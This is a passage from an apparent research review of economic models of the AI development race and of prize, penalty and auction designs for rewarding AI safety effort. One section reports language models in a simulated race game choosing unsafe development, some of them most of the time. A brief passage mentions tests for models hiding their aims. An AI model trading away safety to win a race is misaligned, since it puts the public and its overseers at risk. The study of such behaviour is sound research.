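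Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But if the team would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for no benefit. The two effects balance when:

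se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2. With more teams, each wins less often, so its own lack of caution matters less often, but cutting corners still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

A high μ means that capability matters more than haste. Skipping precautions then does little to change who wins, so teams are more careful.

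### When teams know how they compare

If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is proportional to that capability (up to a maximum of 1), so the least capable teams take the biggest risks.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which makes winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the runner-up holds back. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake.

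The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information can both increase the danger here, but neither always does. When enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. More teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

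### Sharing the winner's gains

Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives to good causes, and let *d* measure how much firms dislike this use of the money. At a *d* of 0, they value the donation as much as winning the money themselves. At 1, it is worth no more to them than a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by:

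λ = (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

A smaller gap between winning and losing makes the runner-up less eager to overtake, so the leader can afford more safety. In the example above, the leader had a lead of 0.2 and enmity was 0.5. If *d* is 0.4, the clause has these effects:

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
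| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging 71 percent of the prize, because it would probably have lost that money in a disaster. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join as the race becomes more dangerous. A leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway gains nothing by pledging.

The clause works only if firms believe that the winner will pay, and a company with very powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts. In Bova and colleagues' version, it also takes effect only if every competitor signs. The firms in the model all agree on how dangerous it is to cut corners, but a firm that thought the danger was small would see little reason to give up most of its profit.

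### How much danger a lab accepts to save a month

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no units of time, so it can't show how much delay a developer would accept. Gan models three labs from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If each lab puts half of its computing power into capability research, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as an illustration, not an estimate.

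When labs go slower, they spend longer with dangerous systems but reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by about 64 percent, so delay reduces the total danger.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay reduces this hazard. Gan writes *V* as a percentage, so 1 percent means that *H* falls by 0.01.

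A lab that speeds up weighs three things:

1. Arriving a month sooner adds *V*/*N* to the hazard, because each of the *N* labs accounts for an equal share of the danger.
2. The lab gets its money a month earlier, which is worth the monthly interest rate *r*.
3. Its chance of winning the commercial prize improves, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N.

κ measures how much a head start helps. In the baseline it is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize share π is the part of the industry's eventual value that goes only to the winner. Each lab gets an equal share of the rest if there is no catastrophe.

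Setting the cost equal to the two gains and multiplying by *N* gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, an interest rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize share of 0.5, this is:

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

A racing lab therefore rejects a month's delay unless the delay cuts the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all the labs, the industry would accept the same delay for a cut of only 0.25 percent. It would count the whole hazard, and going faster wouldn't improve its chance of getting the prize, because one of the labs gets it at any pace.

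| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, prize share 0.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, prize share 0.25 | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the prize share brings the racing condition down to 4.5 percent a month. A government could do this by cutting the winner's prize by two-thirds, or by taking half the prize and dividing that half equally among the three labs. Sharing requires a smaller change because it also gives every lab more to lose in a catastrophe. In the simpler contests discussed earlier, which had no shared danger, taxing away half the prize slowed the race by the same amount whether or not the government shared out the money.

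### What happens when every lab does more safety work

Gan's most relevant result for a safety prize concerns labs that all put more computing power into safety.

| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
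| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Safety work reduces the remaining danger, so another month of delay prevents less harm and the labs speed up. If they had kept research at 50 percent, a 25 percent safety share would have cut the chance of catastrophe to about 46 percent. Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of that reduction.

The extra safety work still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, but a common rule on pace lowers it by 69 points without any extra safety work. In this model, a safety prize that left the capability race alone would fall well short of a rule that slowed the race. So would the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each lab free to choose its pace.

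Gan sets these safety shares instead of letting the labs choose them, so the model can't show whether a prize would persuade a lab to do more safety work, only what might follow if it did. The model also leaves out income from customers during the period. At a safety share of 25 percent, the labs put all their remaining computing power into research and serve no customers. A real company needs income from customers, so it might not speed up as much. It might also take the computing power for safety from capability research, which would slow the race directly.

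Gan assumed that labs put half of their computing power into research and then set κ so that this would be their best choice. The 8.3 percent figure therefore isn't evidence of how hard labs race, either.

The assumed level of danger affects how much of the problem comes from the contest. Labs in the model go faster than a common rule would allow because they want to win the prize and because each ignores the danger it imposes on the others. These causes reinforce each other, so the share that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which one he removes first.

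| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance by only 21 percentage points, and the contest accounts for less than half of that reduction on average. In that case, changing the commercial prize would do less good, and making each lab bear the full cost of the danger it creates would matter more.

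### More competitors, or one that holds back

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

Gan also finds that danger rises with the number of labs, although each new lab in his model brings its own computing power. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

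Economists don't all agree on how the number of competitors affects risk. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional players make everyone less reckless. This result and the exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model make the number of competitors an unreliable guide to risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

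In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can still make AGI safer because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A safety prize paid in cash or computing power could have the same side effect, since the winner could spend it on capability research.

They are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by a single firm. They argue that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's baseline, when one lab almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve. With a smaller commercial prize, rivals might even respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

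### When rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. In practice, a company can watch its rivals and respond, which could make restraint easier to sustain. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and let safety research catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

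In their model, safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that either firm can develop AI. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on λ, the rate at which disasters occur when the firms race:

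- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms would generally prefer that they both keep to the safe pace, but if one firm is going to race regardless, the other does better to race too. This fits Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves little, but it also allows for the mutual slowdown that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

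Faster safety progress discourages racing here, the opposite of its effect in Gan's model. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the disaster rate is 0.4 whenever AI is ahead of safety. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the lower limit is 0.5, so the firms race. If it advances at nine-tenths of that speed, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium because the firms lose very little growth by waiting for safety.

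In Gan's model, more safety work reduces what labs gain by slowing down, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress reduces what firms lose by doing so. A safety prize could have both effects, and neither model shows which would be larger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't choose how much safety work to do either, because safety progress comes from outside the firms.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to maintain. If a firm's rival sees its progress only after a delay of *L*, the firm can switch to full speed and build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before the rival responds, where *g* is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. With a six-month delay and a safe pace of half speed, the lead is three months of full-speed development. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track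 unreleased models could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches a similar conclusion for firms that can stop development permanently. If the firms learn about each other's progress too slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting, so each holds back partly because its rival would notice if it didn't. Continual adjustment is closer to how AI companies operate, as long as they can tell what their rivals are doing.

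### People and language models in a simulated race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a two-player game about an AI race and compared their choices with those of people in an earlier experiment. In each round, each player chooses either safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and gives a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie.

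The winner also risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser faces no setback, however many unsafe steps it took, just as a losing team in Armstrong and colleagues' model suffers no consequences from its own corner-cutting. The table shows a player's average earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

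| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe step against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if they stay safe. But even at the highest level, a single unsafe step is very profitable if the rival doesn't respond, because the player who takes it wins the whole prize instead of sharing it.

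Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The seven language models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of any one model did.

The human results come from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which recruited participants online. A theoretical model of the game predicts that unsafe choices should fall from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the experiment found no clear difference between the two risk levels. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if they were behind or if their opponent had just chosen it. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than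 results from a planned test.

If people do copy their opponents, that gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's idea that restraint can be mutual. The behaviour of those who were behind fits both Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weaker teams take more risks and Liu's model, in which the follower gambles.

The language models' choices are harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model on the game and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Telling models to act as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse executives raised their rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if it were actually helping to run an AI company.

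The game also leaves out the shared danger that is central to the other models. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more or less careful if their rivals and the public could suffer too.

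## Should a safety prize aim to raise total, highest or lowest effort?

The answer depends on how developers' safety effort turns into public safety, and different kinds of safety work do this differently.

Total effort matters when developers share what they find. Suppose each developer searches for prompts that trick language models into helping someone make a biological weapon, and reports them to the others. Every new prompt lets all the developers fix a weakness, whoever found it. If they keep finding the same prompts, total effort overstates the benefit.

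The highest effort matters when one breakthrough protects everyone. Suppose a developer invents a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims. Once the developer publishes the test, rivals can use it too, and the second-best test adds little. A prize for this kind of work should require publication, because a secret test protects only the winner's own users.

Lowest effort matters when any single developer can cause a catastrophe. If several companies hold models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, a thief will go to the one with the weakest security, so improving security at the most careful company makes no difference.

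### Highest and lowest effort in the three-contestant example

Moldovanu and Sela calculate total effort in their example with linear costs, but not the expected highest or lowest effort. The figures below are a new calculation from their formulas.

The contestant with the lowest cost parameter *c* works hardest. Each *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/2 and 1, so the lowest of the three has density 24(1 − c)², and the highest has density 6(2c − 1)². With one prize, a contestant's effort is A(c), so:

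Expected highest effort = ∫ 24(1 − c)² A(c) dc = 119/3 − 56 ln 2 ≈ 0.850

Expected lowest effort = ∫ 6(2c − 1)² A(c) dc = 17/3 − 8 ln 2 ≈ 0.121

Both integrals run from 1/2 to 1. With two equal prizes, (A(c) + B(c))/2 replaces A(c), and the results are 14 ln 2 − 55/6 ≈ 0.537 and 2 ln 2 − 7/6 ≈ 0.220.

| Expected effort | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Middle | 0.39 | 0.40 |
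| Lowest | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.16 |

Splitting the budget cuts the highest effort by 37 percent and raises the lowest by 81 percent, while the middle contestant's effort hardly changes. One prize is therefore the better choice for raising total or highest effort, and two prizes are better for raising the lowest. Galton's three-to-one split gives results halfway between the two columns, so it is never the best choice here.

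Accidents fall between the total-effort and lowest-effort cases. An accident can happen at any developer, not just the least careful one that a thief would target, but an extra precaution usually helps most where there are few already. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident if it makes no effort, and every 0.25 units of effort halve that chance. Across the types in the example, the average chance is 4.7 percent with one prize and 3.9 percent with two equal prizes, even though the second prize reduces total effort.

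### Paying for the best result

A single prize is also best for highest effort in contests beyond this example. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) proves that no other fixed division of the budget produces a better winning entry on average when costs are linear. The paper compares a single prize with the division TopCoder used for some of its programming contests, which gave two-thirds to the winner and one-third to the runner-up.

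They also found that when the highest effort wins a single prize, the best entry accounts for at least half of expected total effort. In the three-contestant example, it accounts for 62 percent. If only the best result matters, the effort spent on the other entries is wasted, which is a reason to consider hiring one developer instead.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) finds that a designer who can also limit entry gets the highest individual effort from a contest with two contestants and one prize.

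### Penalties for coming last

A designer who worries about the least careful developer could penalise that developer instead of rewarding the others. Two equal prizes already do this to some extent. In a contest between three developers, giving £50 to each of the top two has the same effect on effort as giving all three £50 and taking it back from whoever comes last.

If nobody can leave the contest, a £100 penalty makes everyone work twice as hard as two £50 prizes would, because the penalty is twice as large as each prize. In the example, the expected highest effort is 1.07, the lowest is 0.44 and the total is 2.32, all higher than with a single £100 prize.

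Penalizing the worst contestant can also raise the highest effort. Kamijo (2014), in *A theory of sanctions*, explains that a penalty pushes the least able contestants to work harder, so those above them have to work harder to stay ahead. The very ablest still work harder for a prize than for a penalty of the same size. Kamijo's later paper, *Rewards versus punishments in additive, weakest-link, and best-shot contests* (2016), finds that a penalty can raise the highest effort more than a prize does when the gap in ability is small enough. A prize can raise the lowest effort more when the gap is very large.

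Penalties can cost the designer money too. A firm that dismisses a worker may have to pay compensation and find a replacement, and a regulator that fines a developer may have to defend the fine in court. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2010), in *Carrots and Sticks*, compare the two instruments when the designer's budget must cover these costs. Let γ be the cost of imposing £1 of penalty, and measure ability by 1/*c*. If the hazard rate of ability rises, the designer should penalise only the last of *n* contestants when:

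(n − 1) × (expected lowest ability) > γ × (expected second-highest ability)

Otherwise, it should reward only the first. In the three-contestant example, the left side is 2 × 1.16 and the right side is 1.36γ, so the penalty produces more total effort per pound unless each pound of penalty costs the designer more than about £1.70.

Ability can also change over time. Kamijo considers contestants who become more able the harder they work. Once a prize is the better choice for raising their total effort, it stays better, because the more able contestants practise more and widen their lead. A penalty that is better at first may not stay better, so a regulator that starts with penalties might later find that prizes work better.

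### What happens if developers can leave

All of this changes if a contestant can avoid the penalty by staying out. Thomas and Wang (2013), in *Optimal Punishment in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, study a contest with one prize *V* and a penalty *P* for the last of those who enter. With *k* potential contestants, the proportion of types who enter is:

1 − (P/V)^(1/(k − 1))

In the example with three potential contestants, a penalty worth 4 percent of the prize keeps the weakest 20 percent of types from entering. Those just above them also do less, because they face fewer rivals they could beat. The penalty reduces expected total effort from 1.36 to 1.33 and expected lowest effort from 0.12 to 0.10, counting those who stay out as zero. Expected highest effort stays at about 0.85.

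Moldovanu and colleagues find that some penalty always raises total effort if penalties cost the designer nothing, even when contestants can leave. Thomas and Wang find that the best penalty is often zero. The results differ because Moldovanu and colleagues include contestants with almost no ability, who contribute almost nothing before they leave, while Thomas and Wang assume that even the weakest contestants can do useful work. Thomas and Wang's assumption fits professional developers better. They also find that penalties become less useful for raising total effort as costs become more convex.

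Other designs can limit the damage. Liu and Lu (2023), in *Optimal orchestration of rewards and punishments in rank-order contests*, find that total effort is highest with one prize for the best contestant and at most one penalty for the worst. *Optimal Contests with Negative Prizes* instead recommends an entry fee and a minimum effort. The fees enlarge the prize, and everyone receives something if nobody reaches the minimum, so weaker contestants still enter.

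An AI developer that leaves a voluntary scheme but keeps selling its model escapes the penalty and may become more dangerous. If it can leave only by withdrawing the model, its departure removes the developer making the least safety effort. A regulator that wants to penalize last place should therefore make participation a condition of deployment.

### A minimum standard

A penalty based on rank can't guarantee that everyone makes some effort, because the least able type still does nothing. The regulator must also penalise somebody even if every developer has been careful. A minimum standard avoids both problems, provided that the regulator can measure effort itself, not just rank developers.

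*Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2021) studies a designer who wants as many contestants as possible to reach a target. If the designer can reward only rank, they should give equal prizes to a certain number of top contestants. If they can measure effort, they should split the budget equally among everyone who reaches the target. The table applies these schemes to the three-contestant example with a budget of 1.

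| Target effort | Reach it with one prize | Reach it with two equal prizes | Reach it with equal shares for all who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 36% |

The designer could set the target as high as 1/3 and everyone would still reach it, because each contestant would receive at least 1/3 of the budget and even the least able would spend no more than that. The lowest effort would be 0.33 for certain, compared with an average of 0.22 under two equal prizes. But nobody would exceed the target, so total effort would be 1 and the highest only 0.33. Such a target would suit security against theft, but not the search for a breakthrough.

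Sela and Megidish find that a high minimum can make equal shares better than a single prize at raising the highest effort as well as the total. With a minimum of 1 in the example, the expected highest effort is about 0.74 with equal shares and 0.71 with a single prize.

### How do safety costs rise?

The shape of the cost function matters most for total effort. With the quadratic costs used earlier, two equal prizes become slightly better than one for the total, but the best choices for highest and lowest effort stay the same:

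| Expected effort with quadratic costs | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Lowest | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Total | 1.72 | 1.78 |

Little evidence shows which shape fits AI developers. The AI race models described earlier assume a relationship between safety work and safety without measuring it, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured it at a real company.

A developer's cost of safety effort may be concave while it can reuse testing software it has already built, and may become convex once it has fixed the obvious problems or hired most of the available specialists.

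The answer depends on whether effort means money spent or risk removed, just as it depends in the capability race on whether effort means computing power or progress. If every £10 million halves the remaining risk from a model, costs are linear in money spent but convex in risk removed. The public cares about the risk, which is a reason to expect convex costs even without an estimate.

A designer who doesn't know the shape of the cost curve can compare the losses from each wrong choice. In the three-contestant example, offering one prize when costs are quadratic loses about 4 percent of the best total effort, while splitting the budget 63 to 37 when costs are linear loses about 11 percent. A single prize is therefore the safer guess for total effort unless convex costs are much more likely.

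This reverses if the contestants are equally able and know it. As shown earlier, giving equal prizes to everyone except the last-place contestant then does as well as a single prize when costs are linear and better when they are convex, so the designer loses nothing by splitting the budget this way.

### When one developer is much larger

Neither version describes a contest among a few AI developers of very different sizes. Everyone knows which companies have the most researchers and computing power, and Moldovanu and Sela's theorem doesn't cover a contest with a known favourite.

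Cohen and Sela find in *Allocation of Prizes in Asymmetric Allpay Auctions* that, even when costs are linear, several prizes rather than one may maximise total effort if contestants know that they value the prizes differently. A large developer that can do safety work more cheaply resembles a contestant who values the prize more.

Suppose a large developer has a cost parameter of 1/2, two smaller ones each have a cost parameter of 1, and all three know this. With a single prize of 1, there is an equilibrium in which one of the smaller developers stays out, and no other equilibrium produces more total effort. The table compares this equilibrium with the outcome under two equal prizes.

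| Expected effort | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Both smaller developers together | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Highest | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.17 |

With one prize, the smaller developers have little hope of winning, so they put in little effort. With two prizes, they compete with each other for second place, and the large developer still has to work to stay ahead of them. The second prize raises both total and lowest effort, although a single prize is better for raising the highest effort.

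The opposite held in the earlier example from Cohen and colleagues, where two strong players faced one weak one and a second prize was wasteful. A regulator that wants the most total effort from three developers therefore needs to know whether there is one leader and two smaller companies, or two leaders and one company far behind.

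## How would a contest for safer AI models work, and does it improve on a fixed standard?

A contest gives developers a reason to exceed a fixed standard, but the regulator has to pay for the extra effort and could sometimes get as much effort by raising the standard. The auction that Bornstein and colleagues propose illustrates both the benefit and the drawbacks.

The regulator announces a compliance threshold, a deadline and a premium. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits the model. The regulator scores the models, bars any that fall below the threshold from deployment, and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may deploy, but only the one with the safer model receives the premium, so about half of the entrants win it.

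### Why a threshold alone gets no more than the threshold

Suppose it costs £30 million to reach the threshold. A developer that spends less can't deploy its model and loses the money, while spending more brings no further benefit. Each developer therefore spends exactly £30 million if deployment is worth more than that to it, and nothing otherwise.

This assumes that customers don't pay extra for safety. If they did, some developers would exceed the threshold anyway.

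### What the premium adds

Let *p* be the cost of reaching the threshold, *v* the value of the premium to a particular developer, and *F*(*v*) the share of entrants who value it less. Developers who value the premium more spend more, so, as in Moldovanu and Sela's model, each in effect chooses which type to copy. Copying type *y* beats a random rival with probability *F*(*y*), for an expected payoff of the value of deployment plus vF(y) − b(y), where *b* is spending. The first-order condition is:

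b′(v) = vF′(v)

A developer who places no value on the premium spends only *p*. Adding up the changes from there gives the equilibrium bid:

b(v) = p + vF(v) − ∫ F(z) dz

The integral runs from 0 to *v*. Bornstein and colleagues scale all values to lie between 0 and 1, and assume the premium is worth at most 1/2. If every value from 0 to 1/2 is equally likely among entrants, *F*(*v*) is 2*v* and the bid is *p* + *v*². The average bid is then 1/12, or about 0.083, above the cost of the threshold.

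If 1 stands for £100 million, the figures are:

| Value of the premium to the developer | Chance of winning it | Spending above the threshold | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 20% | £1 million | £1 million |
| £25 million | 50% | £6.25 million | £6.25 million |
| £40 million | 80% | £16 million | £16 million |
| £50 million | 100% | £25 million | £25 million |

Extra spending averages £8.3 million per developer, or £16.7 million per pair. The figure for a pair equals the average value of the premium to whichever of the two developers values it less. As in Yoon's formula, the strongest loser determines how hard the winner has to work.

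The formula applies only if developers value the premium differently. They probably would if the premium were faster approval, but a cash payment is worth much the same to everyone. If all developers valued it at exactly £25 million, they would randomise their extra spending between zero and £25 million, with an average of £12.5 million.

The size of the premium also matters. Bornstein and colleagues suggest a $10,000 tax credit as one example, but no developer would spend more than an extra $10,000 to win it. Elsewhere, they imagine that deploying a new model is worth $3 billion to Google. In their simulations, the premium averages a quarter of a developer's total value, which would be about $1 billion for that model.

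### What the simulations measured

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by up to 20 percent and participation by up to 15 percent, compared with a threshold alone. They calculated both figures from their own equilibrium formulas. They also simulated 100,000 contests between two developers and confirmed that a developer is worse off if it departs from the predicted bid. No companies or human subjects took part.

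The 20 percent gain is in money spent on compliance. The simulations don't estimate how much safer that spending would make the models. The gain in spending depends on the threshold. With the simulations' uniform distributions, the formula implies that average spending is about 19 percent above the threshold cost when that cost is 0.25, 12 percent above when it is 0.5, and 10 percent above when it is 0.75.

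These are approximations, because the formula counts every developer whose total value exceeds the threshold cost as an entrant. With a threshold cost of 0.25, a developer that values deployment at 0.15 and the premium at 0.15 would lose money on average, so it would stay out, which changes the mix of rivals the others face.

Higher participation doesn't necessarily improve safety either. A developer that stays out of the contest can't legally deploy its model, so higher participation mainly means more products on the market. It improves safety only if some of the new participants would otherwise have deployed illegally or in another country.

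The comparison also doesn't hold spending equal, because developers in the auction can win premiums, while those facing the threshold alone get only the right to deploy. The simulations therefore show that paying for extra safety produces more of it, but not that an auction is the best way to pay.

### Half the entrants win, so the budget is spread thinly

With a fixed budget, the regulator has to make each premium smaller as more developers enter. Suppose four developers compete for £100. The regulator pairs them at random, and the safer developer in each pair wins a premium of £50. The safest developer always wins, the next safest beats two of its three possible opponents, the third beats one, and the least safe beats none. Their average winnings are £50, £33.33, £16.67 and £0.

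Random pairing is therefore equivalent to a set of prizes that fall in equal steps from first place to last. Bornstein and colleagues suggest dropping the random pairing and paying each developer according to the share of competitors it beats. This has almost the same effect on incentives, but the second-safest developer no longer risks losing out because it was paired with the safest.

The table applies the earlier theory to this division. The budget is 1 and abilities are spread evenly, as in Zhang's example. Effort means effort above the threshold.

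| Developers and costs | One prize | Equal prizes for the top half | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, linear | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10, linear | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4, quadratic | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 10, quadratic | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.58 |

With linear costs, random pairs produce little more than half the total effort of a single prize when there are four developers, and well under half when there are ten. With quadratic costs, the loss is smaller and disappears when there are ten developers. But equal prizes for the top half do better than random pairs in every row.

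Spreading prizes usually gets more effort from the least careful contestant. That matters less here because the threshold already sets a minimum. The premium only needs to increase effort above that minimum, and a single prize does this best when costs are linear.

There are still reasons to split the budget among several winners. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) studies contestants who choose only whether to enter, not how hard to work. If they all have the same entry cost, the best contest gives equal prizes, and the number of winners is slightly below the budget divided by that cost. With a budget of £100 and an entry cost of £5, that means fewer than 20 prizes of a little over £5 each. This would suit a regulator whose main problem was persuading developers to submit their models. Sela and Megidish found that equal shares can also be better than a single prize when the minimum effort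 is high.

A regulator might also see no benefit in safety beyond a certain level. Elkind and colleagues consider a designer who values extra effort only between a lower and an upper limit. Equal prizes for a suitable number of top contestants then give the designer at least half the value that the best rank-based contest would.

### What the model takes for granted

For their auction, Bornstein and colleagues assume that one score can measure how safe a model is, and that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. They suggest combining several measures into a weighted score, and leave the details of testing to future work. A separate problem is whether any score would still measure safety once developers compete to raise it.

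The paper also assumes that safer models cost more. It tests this with image classifiers trained to identify gender from photographs, measuring how much their error rates differed between racial groups. As the minority group's share of the training data rose from 5 to 50 percent, the gap fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent reduced the gap by 6.8, and raising it from 25 to 50 percent reduced it by 6.4. This fits mildly convex costs, but the evidence comes from one dataset and concerns fairness rather than catastrophic risk.

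The auction model's most important omission is the capability race. In the model, the value of deployment is fixed before the contest starts, but in practice it depends on how good a developer's AI model is and how soon it reaches the market. Safety work can therefore reduce a developer's commercial lead as well as cost money.

This makes faster approval a very different premium from a tax credit. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a model of compliance in the drug industry, recommends rewarding compliant firms with priority review vouchers, which entitle them to a faster review. The paper suggests that the same approach could apply to AI safety testing and notes that vouchers wouldn't need direct taxpayer funding.

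Faster approval would connect the safety contest to the capability race, because the safer developer would reach the market sooner. If a lead in approval had the same effect as a head start in Gan's baseline, a three-month lead would raise a developer's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 56%. But the regulator can offer that lead only if ordinary approval takes longer than three months. The reward depends on making other developers wait, and developers would lobby to shorten the wait.

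The regulator would also need the power to block deployment. The White House accord doesn't provide this, since it is voluntary and, as Gan notes, sets no penalties.

### Raising the standard instead

In the example with a £30 million threshold, the premium raises average spending to £38.3 million. The regulator could instead set a standard that costs £38.3 million to meet. Every developer that stays in the market would then spend that much, and the regulator wouldn't have to pay any premiums.

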